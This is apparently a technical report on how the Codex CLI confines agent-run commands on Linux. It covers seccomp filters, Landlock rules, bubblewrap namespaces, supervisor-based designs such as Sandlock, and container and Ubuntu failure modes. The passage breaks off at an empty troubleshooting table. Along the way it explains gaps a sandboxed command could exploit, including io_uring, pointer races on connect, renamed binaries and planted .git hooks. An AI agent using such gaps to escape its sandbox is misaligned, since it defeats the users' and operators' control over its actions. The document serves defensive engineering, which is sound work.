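As the last row shows, if a session requires the proxy, a command without the bridge gets no network access, even under a policy that would normally allow everything. Pull request 11293 also makes the helper stop if it finds no usable proxy address on the local machine. With full network access and no proxy, `gdb` and `strace` can work again unless something else on the system blocks them.

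The proxy remained part of the design in November 2026, when Bolin gave it its own section alongside the macOS, Linux and Windows implementations.

### Refusing some calls or allowing only some

Codex lists the system calls to refuse and allows all others. Both the Linux manual page and the docs.rs page on seccompiler recommend listing the allowed calls instead. With a list of refusals, somebody has to notice each dangerous call that a new kernel introduces and add it to the list. The manual page also says that a program can often get past a refusal by expressing the same value in a different form.

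Codex's history supports this advice. Linux has had io_uring since 2019 and `process_vm_readv` since 2012, so OpenAI could have blocked both from the start, but it began blocking them only in February and April 2026. A filter based on a list of allowed calls would have refused them all along unless OpenAI had deliberately allowed them.

An allow-list suits a program that does one known job. Seccomp's original strict mode is an extreme example, permitting only four system calls for programs that only compute. For longer lists, the seccompiler documentation advises developers to run every part of their program and record which calls it makes. OpenAI can't do this for Codex because it doesn't know which compilers, databases and test tools users will run.

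Such a list can also break a program that hasn't changed. Most programs make system calls through the C library, and a new version of the library may use different calls. This happened in 2021 with Docker, whose default filter is an allow-list. A new version of the C library switched to `clone3` to start threads, older versions of Docker refused the call with `EPERM`, and programs in containers with the new library failed. In Codex, a similar error might lead the model to waste time trying to repair the user's code.

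The most important rule works like an allow-list. It permits one address family and refuses all others, so the filter needs no update to refuse new kinds of network socket. The remaining danger is a new way to obtain or use a socket that avoids the system calls the filter lists, as io_uring did.

A list of blocked system calls seems better than a list of allowed ones for a tool that must run almost any program, as long as the list isn't the only barrier. Bubblewrap adds a separate network namespace, which doesn't depend on the list being complete. The legacy Landlock path has no such namespace, so its network ban depends entirely on the filter.

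### Why Codex does not use Landlock's port rules

Landlock has been able to restrict TCP since ABI version 4. A ruleset can deny connecting or binding to all TCP ports except those it specifically allows. OpenAI could have used this when it built the Linux sandbox in spring 2025, but it would have been a poor way to block the network.

When OpenAI designed the sandbox, Landlock could not control UDP. With Landlock alone, a command could have sent data out through name lookups or HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, even with every TCP port closed. Brandt and colleagues had to close the same gap with seccomp. Matthieu Buffet, a Landlock contributor, had proposed UDP rules in September 2024 and expected them to become part of ABI version 6 (Buffet, 2024, *Add UDP bind+connect access control*), but they were still a proposal when the sandbox was designed.

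Older kernels would have been a bigger problem. On kernels before Linux 6.7, such as those Debian 12 and Ubuntu 22.04 originally shipped with, Landlock's best-effort mode would have dropped the port restrictions without an error, leaving commands with full network access. Seccomp filters have existed since Linux 3.5, released in 2012, so they work on practically any kernel a Codex user is likely to have.

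UDP control finally arrived in ABI version 10 with Linux 7.2, as Cervesato (2026), in *landlock08: add UDP bind/connect test variants*, notes in a change to a kernel test suite. It consists of two access rights:

- `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_UDP` controls which local port a socket may use. It also applies when the kernel picks a port automatically, as it does when a program sends its first message, according to the documentation for the change.
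- `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_SEND_UDP` controls the remote port, whether the program sets it once with `connect` or names it in each message.

A ruleset that handled these rights and the two TCP rights, without rules to allow any ports, would block ordinary traffic over both protocols. Landlock can do this even for `sendmsg` because it checks inside the kernel, where the destination is known. Buffet (2026) explains in *Add UDP send+connect access control* that the check happens when a program sets a destination, not each time it sends data to one already set, which keeps the overhead low.

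Landlock still would not replace the filter. The TCP and UDP rights don't cover other kinds of network socket, such as those that `ping` uses, whereas Codex's filter uses one condition to refuse them all. In an earlier version of the UDP proposal, from December 2025, Buffet also recommended preventing processes that don't need UDP from creating UDP sockets at all. Codex's filter does this when the network is off.

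The port rules would be more useful for partial access. On the Landlock path, where Codex can't use its proxy bridge, they could allow connections to TCP port 443 for encrypted web traffic and block other ports. But a Landlock port rule applies to every address, so a command could send a stolen key to any server that listens on port 443. The proxy can limit traffic to named domains, which is much closer to what a user installing packages needs.

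## Why can a seccomp filter not inspect what a pointer refers to?

Codex's filter refuses `connect` whether a command is trying to reach a remote server or a database on the same machine. A seccomp rule cannot distinguish the two, because `connect` identifies the destination with a pointer, a number that gives the location of data in the program's memory. The filter receives this number but cannot read the data stored there.

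### Two calls compared

Suppose a program on Ana's computer connects to a web server. It calls `socket` and then `connect`, each with three arguments:

| Argument | `socket` | `connect` |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, the address family for IPv4 | 5, the descriptor of the new socket |
| Second | 1, for a continuous stream of data | 140723412336640, a location in memory |
| Third | 0, for the default protocol | 16, the length in bytes of the data at that location |

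A rule for `socket` only has to compare the first argument, the address family, with a fixed number. For `connect`, the second argument points to a structure, a group of values stored together, that starts with the family. The port and the server's IP address come next, or a path for a Unix socket.

A filter cannot identify the destination from its memory location, which changes from one run to the next and can hold any destination. The length is also unreliable, because the kernel accepts an IPv4 address in a longer structure than it needs. The descriptor doesn't help either, because number 5, for example, can refer to any kind of socket.

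### The missing instruction and the race

Seccomp filters use classic BPF, the original form of BPF. A filter can load the system call's number and arguments from the kernel's record of the call, but classic BPF has no instruction for reading the calling process's memory.

Adding one would not be enough. Imagine a filter that could read memory and allowed `connect` only to `127.0.0.1`, so that Ana's tests could use a local database. Threads of one program share their memory, so this could happen:

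1. The first thread stores the address `127.0.0.1` in memory and calls `connect`.
2. The filter reads the address and allows the call.
3. A second thread replaces the address with that of an outside server.
4. The kernel reads the address from memory and connects to the outside server.

The filter checked one address and the kernel used another. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The gap between steps 2 and 4 is very short, but a hostile program can keep trying. A second process that shares the memory can interfere in the same way.

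Seccomp filters cannot follow pointers, which prevents races where another thread changes the memory after a filter has checked it. Such races are common in tools that intercept system calls, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Filters can safely check plain numbers because these reach the kernel in the processor's registers, and the kernel saves them on entry where another thread cannot overwrite them.

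### What this costs Codex

In the standard mode, commands can create only Unix sockets, so the pointer problem mainly keeps them from reaching local services. A test's own database and Docker's background service can both listen on such sockets. The paths that distinguish them are in memory, which the filter can't read, so Codex blocks connections to both.

A seccomp filter can still check whether a pointer is zero, or null, which a program passes when it has no data to point to. The C library's `send` function passes a null destination pointer when it calls `sendto` on a connected socket, since the message needs no separate destination. The May 2026 rules in *zerobox-linux-sandbox* block all `sendto` calls. OpenAI could probably allow those with a null destination pointer, which would make `send` work on socket pairs without letting commands choose a destination.

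File access is harder to filter because `openat`, the usual call for opening a file, takes a pointer to the path, which a filter cannot follow. The options are in a separate number, so a filter could refuse all attempts to open files for writing, but it could not make an exception for `~/shop`. Even if a filter could read the path, that would not reliably identify the file. The same path can lead to different files depending on the current directory, symbolic links and mounts, and another program can change a link after the check.

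Some newer calls, such as `clone3`, which starts processes and threads, put even their options in a structure. The older `clone` passes its options as a number, so a filter can block calls that create a new user namespace and still let programs start threads. With `clone3`, the filter has to allow or refuse every call. The same is true of `openat2`, a newer version of `openat` that lets a program require, for instance, that a path not lead outside a given directory.

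The rules from May 2026 allow both calls. If OpenAI wanted to ban new namespaces with seccomp, it would have to refuse `clone3` altogether. In the LWN discussion *clone3() + seccomp = bad* (2025), a commenter named alip, writing about the sandbox Syd, describes the common practice of having the filter return `ENOSYS`, the error for a call that the kernel does not have, so that the C library falls back to `clone`. Programs then lose any features that only `clone3` provides.

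Codex could not simply add `clone3` to its list of blocked system calls, because its filter returns `EPERM`, the error that broke programs in Docker containers in 2021. OpenAI would need a second filter that returns a different error, and the kernel would run both.

### Where Landlock makes its check

Landlock can control files by location because it checks them at a later point. When a command opens a file, the kernel goes through these steps:

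1. It runs the seccomp filter on the call's number and arguments.
2. It copies the path from the command's memory into its own.
3. It follows the path, including any symbolic links, to a file.
4. It checks the Landlock rules for that file.
5. It returns a descriptor for the same file.

If another thread changes the path before step 2, the kernel follows the new path and checks the file it leads to. A change after step 2 has no effect, because the kernel no longer uses the command's copy of the path. In both cases, the kernel checks the file it is about to open.

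Landlock's port rules work similarly, because the kernel copies the destination before the check. Landlock's namespace controls also apply inside the kernel, so they work the same whether a program uses `clone` or `clone3`.

Seccomp can still cover gaps in Landlock, such as `chmod`, but only by refusing the call for every file.

### Copying the structure before the filter runs

Kernel developers have discussed for years how to let filters inspect the data a pointer refers to, a feature they call deep argument inspection. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's filesystem layer, and Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, led a session on it at the 2019 Linux Plumbers Conference. The session ended without a conclusion, as the news site LWN reported in *Deep argument inspection for seccomp*.

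*Seccomp and deep argument inspection* (Edge, 2020) quotes Cook as saying that inspecting the pointers of all calls would be "extremely disruptive for very little gain". His message, quoted in *Re: seccomp feature development*, mentions the aliases and differing lifetimes of pathnames among the difficulties. He proposed instead to inspect pointers only for calls such as `clone3` and `openat2`, which pass a structure together with its size so that developers can add fields later.

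For these calls, the kernel would copy the structure before running the filter. Both the filter and the call would then use the copy, which the program cannot change. This would remove the race, but every affected call would need new code to find and use the copy.

Structures that grow over time cause another difficulty, because a filter may receive a structure with a field added after the filter was written. If the field contains only zeros, the program isn't using the new feature and the filter can ignore it. Otherwise the filter should refuse the call, since it wasn't written to handle that field. Classic BPF has no convenient way to check that the rest of a structure is zero, and its maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, ruled out adding one.

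Linus Torvalds also rejected any attempt to follow pointers inside the structures. Codex has allowed `sendmsg` since December 2025, and the argument to `sendmsg` points to a structure that holds another pointer to the destination address, so a filter still could not check that address.

Edge thought the feature might appear before the end of 2020, but it did not. Aleksa Sarai of SUSE, who designed the scheme for extensible structures, raised it again at the 2024 conference. In *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*, Sarai (2024) explains that because seccomp cannot filter on the contents of these structures, the default filters of many containers refuse `openat2`, which keeps programs such as systemd from using its safety features.

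Sarai's slides propose adding the copied structure to the record that the filter reads. The record would then vary in size from call to call, and Sarai did not know how the kernel's check of new filters could handle that. The Linux 7.1 kernel documentation (2026) still states that filters cannot follow pointers.

If kernel developers finish this work, Codex's filter could examine the options of `clone3` and refuse new namespaces without blocking threads. It still could not allow or deny access to files by path. Sarai suggests that the design could also serve calls with fixed-size structures, but the addresses passed to `connect` vary in size and format.

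### Filters in extended BPF

Linux also has a newer form, extended BPF, which many other parts of the kernel use. Its programs can be longer and more complex, and they can call functions that the kernel provides. With extended BPF, a filter could handle a structure of varying size without any change to the old language.

Cook has resisted using extended BPF for seccomp filters since at least 2018. He wrote then that he wanted "absolutely zero surprises when it comes to seccomp", and extended BPF was changing fast. Using it would also connect the filters to much more kernel code, where a bug could weaken every sandbox built on seccomp.

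The change would not remove the race either, because an extended BPF filter that read the program's memory directly could still check an address just before another thread replaced it. Cook's 2020 slides, *seccomp feature development*, therefore list copying by the kernel as a requirement, whichever language the filters use.

Extended BPF programs can already run at the same points in the kernel as Landlock's checks, where the race does not arise. But loading such a program generally requires administrator rights or a special capability, so Codex could not do it for an ordinary user. Seccomp itself still takes filters in the classic BPF format, according to the Linux 7.1 documentation.

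### Handing the call to a supervisor

User notification has been part of the kernel since Linux 5.0, so every kernel with Landlock also has it. The filter does not decide about a call itself but passes it to another process, the supervisor, which can read memory like any ordinary program. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describe the procedure, which for `connect` would look like this:

1. A sandboxed command calls `connect`. The filter returns the value for user notification, and the kernel pauses the calling thread.
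2. The supervisor receives the call's number and arguments, including the pointer.
3. It copies the destination from the command's memory into its own.
4. It asks the kernel whether the call is still waiting. The command may have ended in the meantime, and an unrelated process may have received its number.
5. It decides what to do and sends a reply, and the command resumes.

The supervisor can safely reply with an error. Since Linux 5.5, it can also tell the kernel to continue with the original call. The kernel then reads the destination from the command's memory again, and another thread may have changed it while the supervisor was deciding. This is the same race as before, but the other thread has much more time to make the change. The manual page therefore strongly warns against using the mechanism for security policy, and accepts "continue" only where something else would stop a dangerous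 call.

A supervisor can avoid the race by carrying out the action itself. For `connect`, it duplicates the command's socket descriptor and connects the socket using its own copy of the destination address. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the command's socket is connected even though the kernel never ran the original call. For a call that opens a file, the supervisor opens the file and places the descriptor in the command's process, which Linux has allowed since version 5.9.

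A supervisor cannot perform every call on behalf of another process. If it calls `chdir`, it changes only its own working directory, and if it calls `execve`, it replaces its own program. Syd still cannot safely handle calls such as `chdir`, `execve` and `clone3`, according to alip, who suggests that Linux add versions of such calls that act on another process.

Codex did not use user notification in the code of May 2026, so no process had to stay behind to decide about calls.

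### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents that combines Landlock, seccomp and user notification. The sandbox needs neither administrator rights nor namespaces, so it is worth comparing with bubblewrap.

Its main principle is to leave every decision to the kernel if the answer is known before the command starts. Landlock enforces the lists of readable and writable directories, and an ordinary seccomp filter refuses calls that no command should make. The supervisor only handles decisions that depend on what a command does while running:

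| Decision | How Sandlock makes it |
|---|---|
| May the command connect to this host? | The supervisor checks its own copy of the address and makes the connection. |
| May it send this web request? | A local proxy checks the method, host and path. |
| Should its file changes be permanent? | The supervisor redirects them to a separate directory, and the user can keep or discard them later. |
| Does starting this program call for tighter limits? | The supervisor reads the program's arguments and can, for example, withdraw network access. |

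If a policy restricts only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it without the supervisor. For rules about particular hosts, Sandlock looks up each hostname once at the start and keeps the result. This prevents an attacker from bypassing the rule by changing the hostname's address later, but it also means users cannot allow a whole domain with a wildcard.

Starting a program is harder to handle because the supervisor cannot do it on the command's behalf and has to let the original `execve` call continue. Before reading the arguments, Sandlock uses `ptrace` to stop every thread and process that could change them, and makes sure it doesn't miss new ones. If the system does not permit this, Sandlock refuses to start the program.

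This part appears to have been new. In *SECCOMP_IOCTL_NOTIF_PIN_ARGS for race-free unotify*, a 3 May proposal to kernel developers, Wang (2026) wrote that Sandlock had to run with extra privileges or accept the race. The paper, which cites references that he and Zheng consulted on 23 May, describes the `ptrace` method instead. In a 23 June message, Wang called that method slow and an ugly workaround.

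#### Measured overhead

Wang and Zheng ran their tests on a six-core workstation with Linux 6.18:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis database, write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Send 256 bytes and receive a reply (median) | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

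An extra 5 ms at startup hardly matters, even to an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute. The Redis result is less informative than it looks, because the test mostly measures work that doesn't involve the supervisor. Wang and Zheng used Sandlock's default static rules, so the supervisor handled little more than the opening of the listening port.

The last row gives the results when the supervisor handles every message. A round trip took almost three times as long, and the slowest 1% took at least 114 µs, compared with 33 µs without a sandbox. Nobody would notice the delay in a request to a language model, which lasts at least a tenth of a second, but a test suite that exchanges millions of small messages with a local server would slow down. Wang and Zheng give no figures for the delay from redirecting file changes. That delay could matter more to developers, because a large build opens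 thousands of files and involves the supervisor each time.

They also ran ten checks of the restrictions, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories and connecting to a host that was not on the list. All ten gave the intended result, but none used competing threads, so they did not test the protection against the race, which is supported only by the design.

#### Stated limits

Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel and Sandlock's own supervisor can be trusted. They treat kernel bugs, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) and attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources as out of scope. They recommend small virtual machines instead for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

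Some of the controls are weaker than they may sound. The supervisor can detect that a command is starting `curl`, but a hostile command could use a renamed copy, so Wang and Zheng treat this as a signal rather than a barrier. The memory limit counts what a program requests through certain calls, so it can contain a buggy program but not a determined attacker. Sandlock can apply its rules to encrypted web requests only if the command trusts a special certificate. Otherwise, it can check only the destination.

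Sandlock also does not run on kernels with a Landlock ABI older than version 6, whereas Codex's Landlock code accepts a weaker ruleset on those kernels.

A supervisor would be most useful to Codex for allowing access to chosen hosts without a network namespace. Codex's own proxy needs such a namespace and works only with bubblewrap. A supervisor could offer something similar on the legacy Landlock path, but this would add another unrestricted process that reads data from a possibly hostile command.

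### Making "continue" safe

Wang has also tried to remove the race from the kernel. On 3 May he proposed that the kernel save a copy of the data that the supervisor checked, and that the code behind each system call use that copy. Brauner (2026) rejected the proposal the next day, objecting to spreading such special cases across the kernel and writing that the idea was "just screaming for security issues".

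In the second version, the kernel carried out a substitute call on the command's behalf. Lutomirski (2026), another kernel developer who works on seccomp, replied that covering a decent range of system calls could require extensive changes, because most are not built to take their data from inside the kernel. He suggested placing protected memory in the command's process instead, and Wang redesigned the proposal to do this.

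Version 7, which Wang (2026) sent on 24 July as *non-cooperative pinned-memfd argument redirect*, works as follows:

1. The supervisor writes the data it has approved, such as a path, into memory that it owns, and seals the memory against further changes.
2. The kernel makes this memory visible inside the command's process. The command can read it but cannot change, move or remove it.
3. The kernel continues the original call, but with a pointer to the sealed data.
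4. After the call, the kernel restores the original pointer, in case the program uses it again.

The command can still change its own copy, but the kernel no longer reads that copy. The kernel also checks the altered call against the other filters on the process, so a supervisor cannot use the mechanism to bypass them.

This would let Sandlock approve the start of a program without using `ptrace`. It would not help with `clone3`, because the kernel rejects attempts to redirect calls that create processes or threads. The 15 July version of Wang's patch supported only x86-64 processors, but Codex also runs on ARM64.

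The proposal was still under review in late July, after seven versions in less than three months. In June, Cook had asked who would use it and said he would rather not make user notification a security boundary at all, because there were "so many corner cases".

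## What happens when the kernel or a container lacks support?

The sandbox helper can confine a command only if the kernel accepts the restrictions. Some kernels have no Landlock, and a container can block system calls that the kernel beneath it supports. Since version 0.115.0, a missing user namespace has been the more likely obstacle, because the default bubblewrap path depends on one. Codex usually refuses to run the command in these cases. With an older Landlock version, it runs the command with fewer restrictions. In early 2026, it could also run commands without its protection for `.git`.

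### What a missing Landlock looks like

A program that asks the kernel for its Landlock version can get several results:

| Result | Usual message | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| `ENOSYS` | Function not implemented | The kernel is older than 5.13, or its builder left Landlock out. |
| `EOPNOTSUPP` | Operation not supported | The kernel contains Landlock but did not start it at boot. |
| `EPERM` | Operation not permitted | A container's seccomp profile refuses the call. |
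| A number from 1 to 4 | None | The kernel supports only part of Codex's ruleset. |

A kernel can contain Landlock without using it because it starts only the security modules on a list. The list comes from the kernel's build settings or from the boot option `lsm=`. Where Landlock is active, the kernel log has a line with "landlock: Up and running", as Salaün notes. This longer form of the earlier version test also prints the error message:

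```
python3 -c 'import ctypes, os; c = ctypes.CDLL(None, use_errno=True); print(c.syscall(444, None, 0, 1), os.strerror(ctypes.get_errno()))'
```

Codex doesn't distinguish between the three errors. In best-effort mode, the Rust library treats each as a sign that the kernel lacks Landlock and reports that it enforced nothing. The helper then returns a `LandlockRestrict` error, and the command does not run. Codex accepts partial support without a message, so it is easier to miss.

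Other programs keep running when Landlock is missing. Salaün's example code does not fail without it, and Octomind, which uses the same Rust library as Codex, logs a message in version 0.23.0 and continues "running without restrictions". Continuing is sensible for a document viewer that restricts itself as an extra precaution. But Codex runs commands that a model has chosen, and the user may have turned off the approval prompts because the sandbox was there, so refusing to run them is the better default.

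When a command fails because the sandbox can't be set up, Codex can ask to run it outside the sandbox if the approval policy allows it. On a machine where every command fails, these requests bring back the approval fatigue the sandbox was meant to reduce, so it's worth fixing the cause of the failures.

Sandbox errors can have causes other than the kernel. Version 0.1.2504301751, a Node.js release from 30 April 2025, could crash with the message "Sandbox was mandated, but no sandbox is available!" on Linux 6.12, which is recent enough to support every Landlock access right in Codex's later ruleset.

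### Pull request 9250: Landlock without the mounts

On 14 January 2026, OpenAI added read-only mounts to the Landlock path, and these needed a user namespace. On systems that denied one, the setup failed before the helper reached Landlock, even though Landlock would have worked.

OpenAI followed about 14 hours later with pull request 9250. If the kernel returned a permission error for the namespace, the helper now skipped the mounts, treated the step as successful and applied Landlock. Any other error still stopped the helper.

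This kept the limits on files outside the workspace, but the pull request doesn't mention warning the user that `.git` had become writable again. Codex was stricter about smaller problems. Tests in the same pull request check that it returns an error if a protected path does not exist, or if `.git` is a pointer file that Codex can't interpret.

Another of its tests reads `/proc/self/status` inside the sandbox and looks for `NoNewPrivs: 1`. A user can run the same check with `codex sandbox`. This confirms that the flag is set, but not that Landlock is active.

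OpenAI did not carry this automatic fallback over to bubblewrap. The spring 2026 README describes Landlock as an explicit option, so a user whose system blocks bubblewrap has to select `use_legacy_landlock`.

### Containers

Processes in a container have their own view of files, the network and other processes, but they run on the host's kernel, whichever distribution the container holds. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* warned that the sandbox may not work in Docker if the host or the container lacks the Landlock or seccomp calls. After the switch to bubblewrap, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists namespaces, setuid `bwrap` and seccomp as the operations a container may block.

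Landlock can be unavailable inside a container even when the host's kernel was built with it. In the January forum thread *Deal with landlock error without using DisableSandbox option* (2025), a user of the Arch Linux package manager `pacman` got a Landlock error inside a Docker container, although the build settings of the host's 6.6 kernel included Landlock. Build settings don't show whether the kernel started Landlock at boot or whether the container allows Landlock calls. Running the Python test inside the container checks both.

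Docker's default seccomp profile has allowed Landlock's three system calls since Docker 23.0, released in 2023. It also lets a process add its own seccomp filters. The legacy Landlock path therefore has a good chance of working in an ordinary Docker container on a suitable host.

An older Docker can make the host appear to lack Landlock when the real cause is an outdated seccomp profile. Recent versions of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, return the error `ENOSYS` for system calls newer than any in the profile.

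Bubblewrap has more trouble because Docker's default filter blocks creating namespaces and mounting filesystems unless the container has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a capability that covers a large part of an administrator's power. Docker's usual AppArmor profile also blocks mounts. Administrators can supply other profiles, so two Docker containers on the same host may give different results.

Running Codex as root in a container does not solve this, and at first it made things worse. Bubblewrap automatically creates a user namespace if an ordinary user needs one, but not for root. Codex requested separate mounts, processes and network without explicitly requesting a user namespace, so in a container whose root user lacked `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, bubblewrap stopped with "Creating new namespace failed: Operation not permitted".

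In March 2026, OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns* made Codex always request a user namespace. Bubblewrap creates that namespace first, which gives it the privileges it needs to create the other namespaces. The fix works only where the container permits user namespaces.

Some containers allow the namespaces but block mounting a new `/proc`. The helper normally mounts one so that it lists only the processes in the command's own namespace. According to the April 2026 README, the `--no-proc` option skips this mount. The command should then have the container's existing `/proc`, which can also list processes outside the sandbox.

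**gVisor** is a container runtime that handles programs' system calls in its own user-space kernel and passes few of them to the host. Landlock therefore works inside gVisor only if gVisor implements Landlock's system calls, even when the host kernel supports them. Bubblewrap likewise needs gVisor to implement each namespace and mount operation it uses, so the test again has to run inside the container.

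#### Overlay filesystems

Docker usually assembles a container's files with OverlayFS, and Landlock rules for an OverlayFS layer don't apply to the merged view that the container sees.

This rarely affects Codex when it runs inside the container. The helper opens `/` and the writable roots there, so its rules apply to the same merged view that commands use. But if someone on the host writes a Landlock rule for the container's upper layer, the directory where OverlayFS stores changes, the rule has no effect on programs that open the same files through the merged view.

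Bind mounts, which developers commonly use to bring a project into a container, behave differently. If Ana mounts `~/shop` at `/workspace`, both paths lead to the same files, and a rule on either directory covers them. A command that deletes `/workspace/src` therefore deletes her source code in `~/shop`. If a command deletes a system program inside the container, only the upper layer changes, and she can create a new container from the image.

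### Ubuntu's limit on user namespaces

On Ubuntu, a program needs an AppArmor profile that allows it to use user namespaces. In version 24.04, a program without such a profile can usually still create the namespace, but AppArmor denies it privileges inside, so the program fails when it tries to use them.

In the Launchpad bug report *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, Ubuntu's developers explain why they planned no profile exempting the standard tools `unshare` and `setns` from the restriction. Both tools are on every Ubuntu system and can start any program in a new namespace, so malware could get around the restriction by calling them. Bubblewrap raises the same concern. Ubuntu's profile for it, `bwrap-userns-restrict`, lets bubblewrap prepare the namespace but denies privileges to the programs it then starts.

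The profile applies to one path, `/usr/bin/bwrap`. Version 0.115.0 of Codex used its own copy of bubblewrap, which the exception didn't cover. Users reported the failure in issue 14919, and an investigation there found that the system's `bwrap` worked on the affected machines while a copy of it elsewhere failed. There were two typical errors:

- "setting up uid map: Permission denied" comes from the step that matches user numbers inside the namespace with those outside.
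- "loopback: Failed RTM_NEWADDR: Operation not permitted" comes from setting up the address through which programs in the new network namespace can reach each other.

Both can look like ordinary permission faults, but the usual causes, disabled user namespaces or a missing `uidmap` package, were not responsible. OpenAI fixed the problem on 17 March 2026 with pull request 14963, which made Codex use `/usr/bin/bwrap` if it existed and its own copy otherwise.

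A related problem appeared within days because some system copies of bubblewrap were too old to start the helper's second stage in the usual way. An early draft of the fix switched to the bundled copy, which could have brought back the AppArmor failure. OpenAI instead kept using the system copy and added another way to start the helper.

By April, Codex also searched outside `/usr/bin`. Ubuntu's exception still depends on the path, so a user with a second copy elsewhere, perhaps in the home directory, could see the old errors again.

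#### Warnings and remedies

Pull request 14963 also moved the warning about a missing `bwrap` from the helper's error output to Codex's own interface, where it appears at startup. This warning can be harmless, since the bundled copy may work. A later change added a warning for when bubblewrap can't create a user namespace. In that case, sandboxed commands will probably fail until the user changes something.

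The remedy depends on the Ubuntu release, according to OpenAI:

- On Ubuntu 25.04, installing the `bubblewrap` package should be enough, because the system already includes the AppArmor profile.
- On Ubuntu 24.04, the user may also have to install `apparmor-profiles` and `apparmor-utils`, copy `bwrap-userns-restrict` from `/usr/share/apparmor/extra-profiles/` to `/etc/apparmor.d/`, and load it with `apparmor_parser -r`.
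- If neither works, an administrator can set `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` to 0.

The last of these removes the restriction for every program on the machine, so OpenAI recommends the profile where possible.

Docker on an Ubuntu host combines both problems. The blog post *fix bwrap ubuntu 24 docker codex cli* describes Codex failing in a container on Ubuntu 24.04, even as root, because the host's AppArmor policy also applies inside the container. The error message pointed to `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`, an older Debian setting unrelated to the failure. Users have to fix this on the host, since installing packages in the container won't help.

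### Windows Subsystem for Linux

Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux programs on Windows. WSL2 has a Linux kernel in a small virtual machine, and Codex treats it like any other Linux system. WSL1 has no Linux kernel and instead translates Linux system calls for Windows. It cannot create the user namespaces that bubblewrap needs, so Codex 0.114 was the last version to support it.

For the first few weeks after the switch, commands on WSL1 failed with an unexplained bubblewrap error. On 12 April 2026, OpenAI changed Codex to detect WSL1 and refuse such commands with a clear message before starting bubblewrap. To detect WSL1, Codex reads the kernel description in `/proc/version`. If the description names a WSL version, Codex uses that version. If it mentions only Microsoft, Codex assumes WSL1.

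The check does not apply to the legacy Landlock path, but selecting it is unlikely to help because there is no Linux kernel to enforce the rules. Users can move to WSL2 or run Codex directly on Windows, where it uses a different sandbox.

In the prerelease 0.115.0-alpha.11, every sandboxed command failed on WSL2, even `pwd`, if the user's list of writable roots included a directory that did not exist. This could happen to people who shared one configuration between Windows and Linux. The Landlock version had worked despite the missing directory, but bubblewrap can't mount one.

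### Did version 0.150.0 make the sandbox fail closed?

According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, versions before 0.150.0 silently allowed access to a path on Linux and Windows when Codex could not work out the path's permissions, for example on a filesystem that Landlock could not inspect. Version 0.150.0, which OpenAI released on 26 August 2026, is supposed to block such paths.

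There is little evidence for this. Vaughan relies on another blog, not on OpenAI's release notes. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026), a third-party list of changes, mentions only an unspecified adjustment to the filesystem sandbox. But that list compares the stable release with the last prerelease, so it would leave out anything OpenAI changed earlier in the series.

Vaughan's explanation also fits Linux poorly. Bubblewrap had replaced Landlock as the default five months earlier. Where Landlock is still used, the kernel denies a handled right unless a rule allows it, on both network drives and local disks. Codex's ruleset allows reading everywhere. Perhaps OpenAI changed how Codex treats an unreadable path when it plans the bubblewrap mounts. That would be a useful improvement, but narrower than "fail closed" suggests. Codex had already been refusing to run commands without an enforced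 Landlock ruleset since 2025.

Vaughan expects upgrades to cause new permission errors in automated jobs that relied on the old behaviour. Tech Dev Notes lists `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED`, which test suites used to detect that the network was off, as no longer recognised. If Codex has also stopped setting it, tests that used to be skipped will run and fail in the sandbox. Vaughan reports that version 0.149.0 removed the `untrusted` approval policy, and that sessions still configured to use it stop at launch.

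Codex can also lose sandbox restrictions on a machine that supports all of them. OpenAI's 18 November notes for version 0.170.0, which Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, include a fix for permission updates and child threads that lost existing sandbox restrictions. Threads here are Codex conversations, not kernel threads. The notes don't list the affected platforms. The bug is a reason to keep Codex up to date even where the kernel needs no changes.

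### Using the container as the boundary

If the sandbox can't run in a container, OpenAI advises users to configure the container to provide the isolation they need, and then start Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. This works on any host that can run the container, and commands no longer fail for lack of namespaces.

With full access, the container still protects the host, but nothing separates a command from the rest of the container. A malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the credentials Codex uses to access the model. OpenAI therefore recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. Full access also makes Codex's web search use live pages by default instead of the stored index, which gives attackers another way to put instructions in front of the model.

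Any host directory that the user mounts is also exposed. If Ana mounts only `~/shop`, commands in the container can't reach her `.bashrc`. But `~/shop/.git` is no longer protected, so a command could plant a hook there that runs when she next uses Git on the host. She could avoid this by giving the container its own clone of the repository and reviewing the changes before she brings them back.

OpenAI publishes an example for Dev Containers, a system that defines a development environment in a configuration file so that an editor can open a project inside that environment. The example has an Ubuntu 24.04 image and a firewall that allows outbound connections only to listed destinations. The firewall partly replaces Codex's network ban, since Docker containers normally have network access. The example also keeps the command history and the Codex configuration when the user rebuilds the container,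 which is convenient but means that a harmful change to the configuration could persist.

The image includes bubblewrap, and the release notes for version 0.121.0 describe it as a secure profile with bubblewrap support. Codex can use its own sandbox inside the container if the container has the necessary capabilities. Granting these capabilities, particularly `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, makes it easier to break out of the container, so the user has to decide whether the sandbox or the container should be the stronger barrier.

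The legacy Landlock path may offer a compromise. In the spring 2026 code, it needs no namespaces or extra capabilities, so it can work under Docker's default profile. It would prevent commands from writing outside the workspace or using the network, but not from changing `.git`. It seems worth trying before resorting to `danger-full-access`.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
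|---|---|---|
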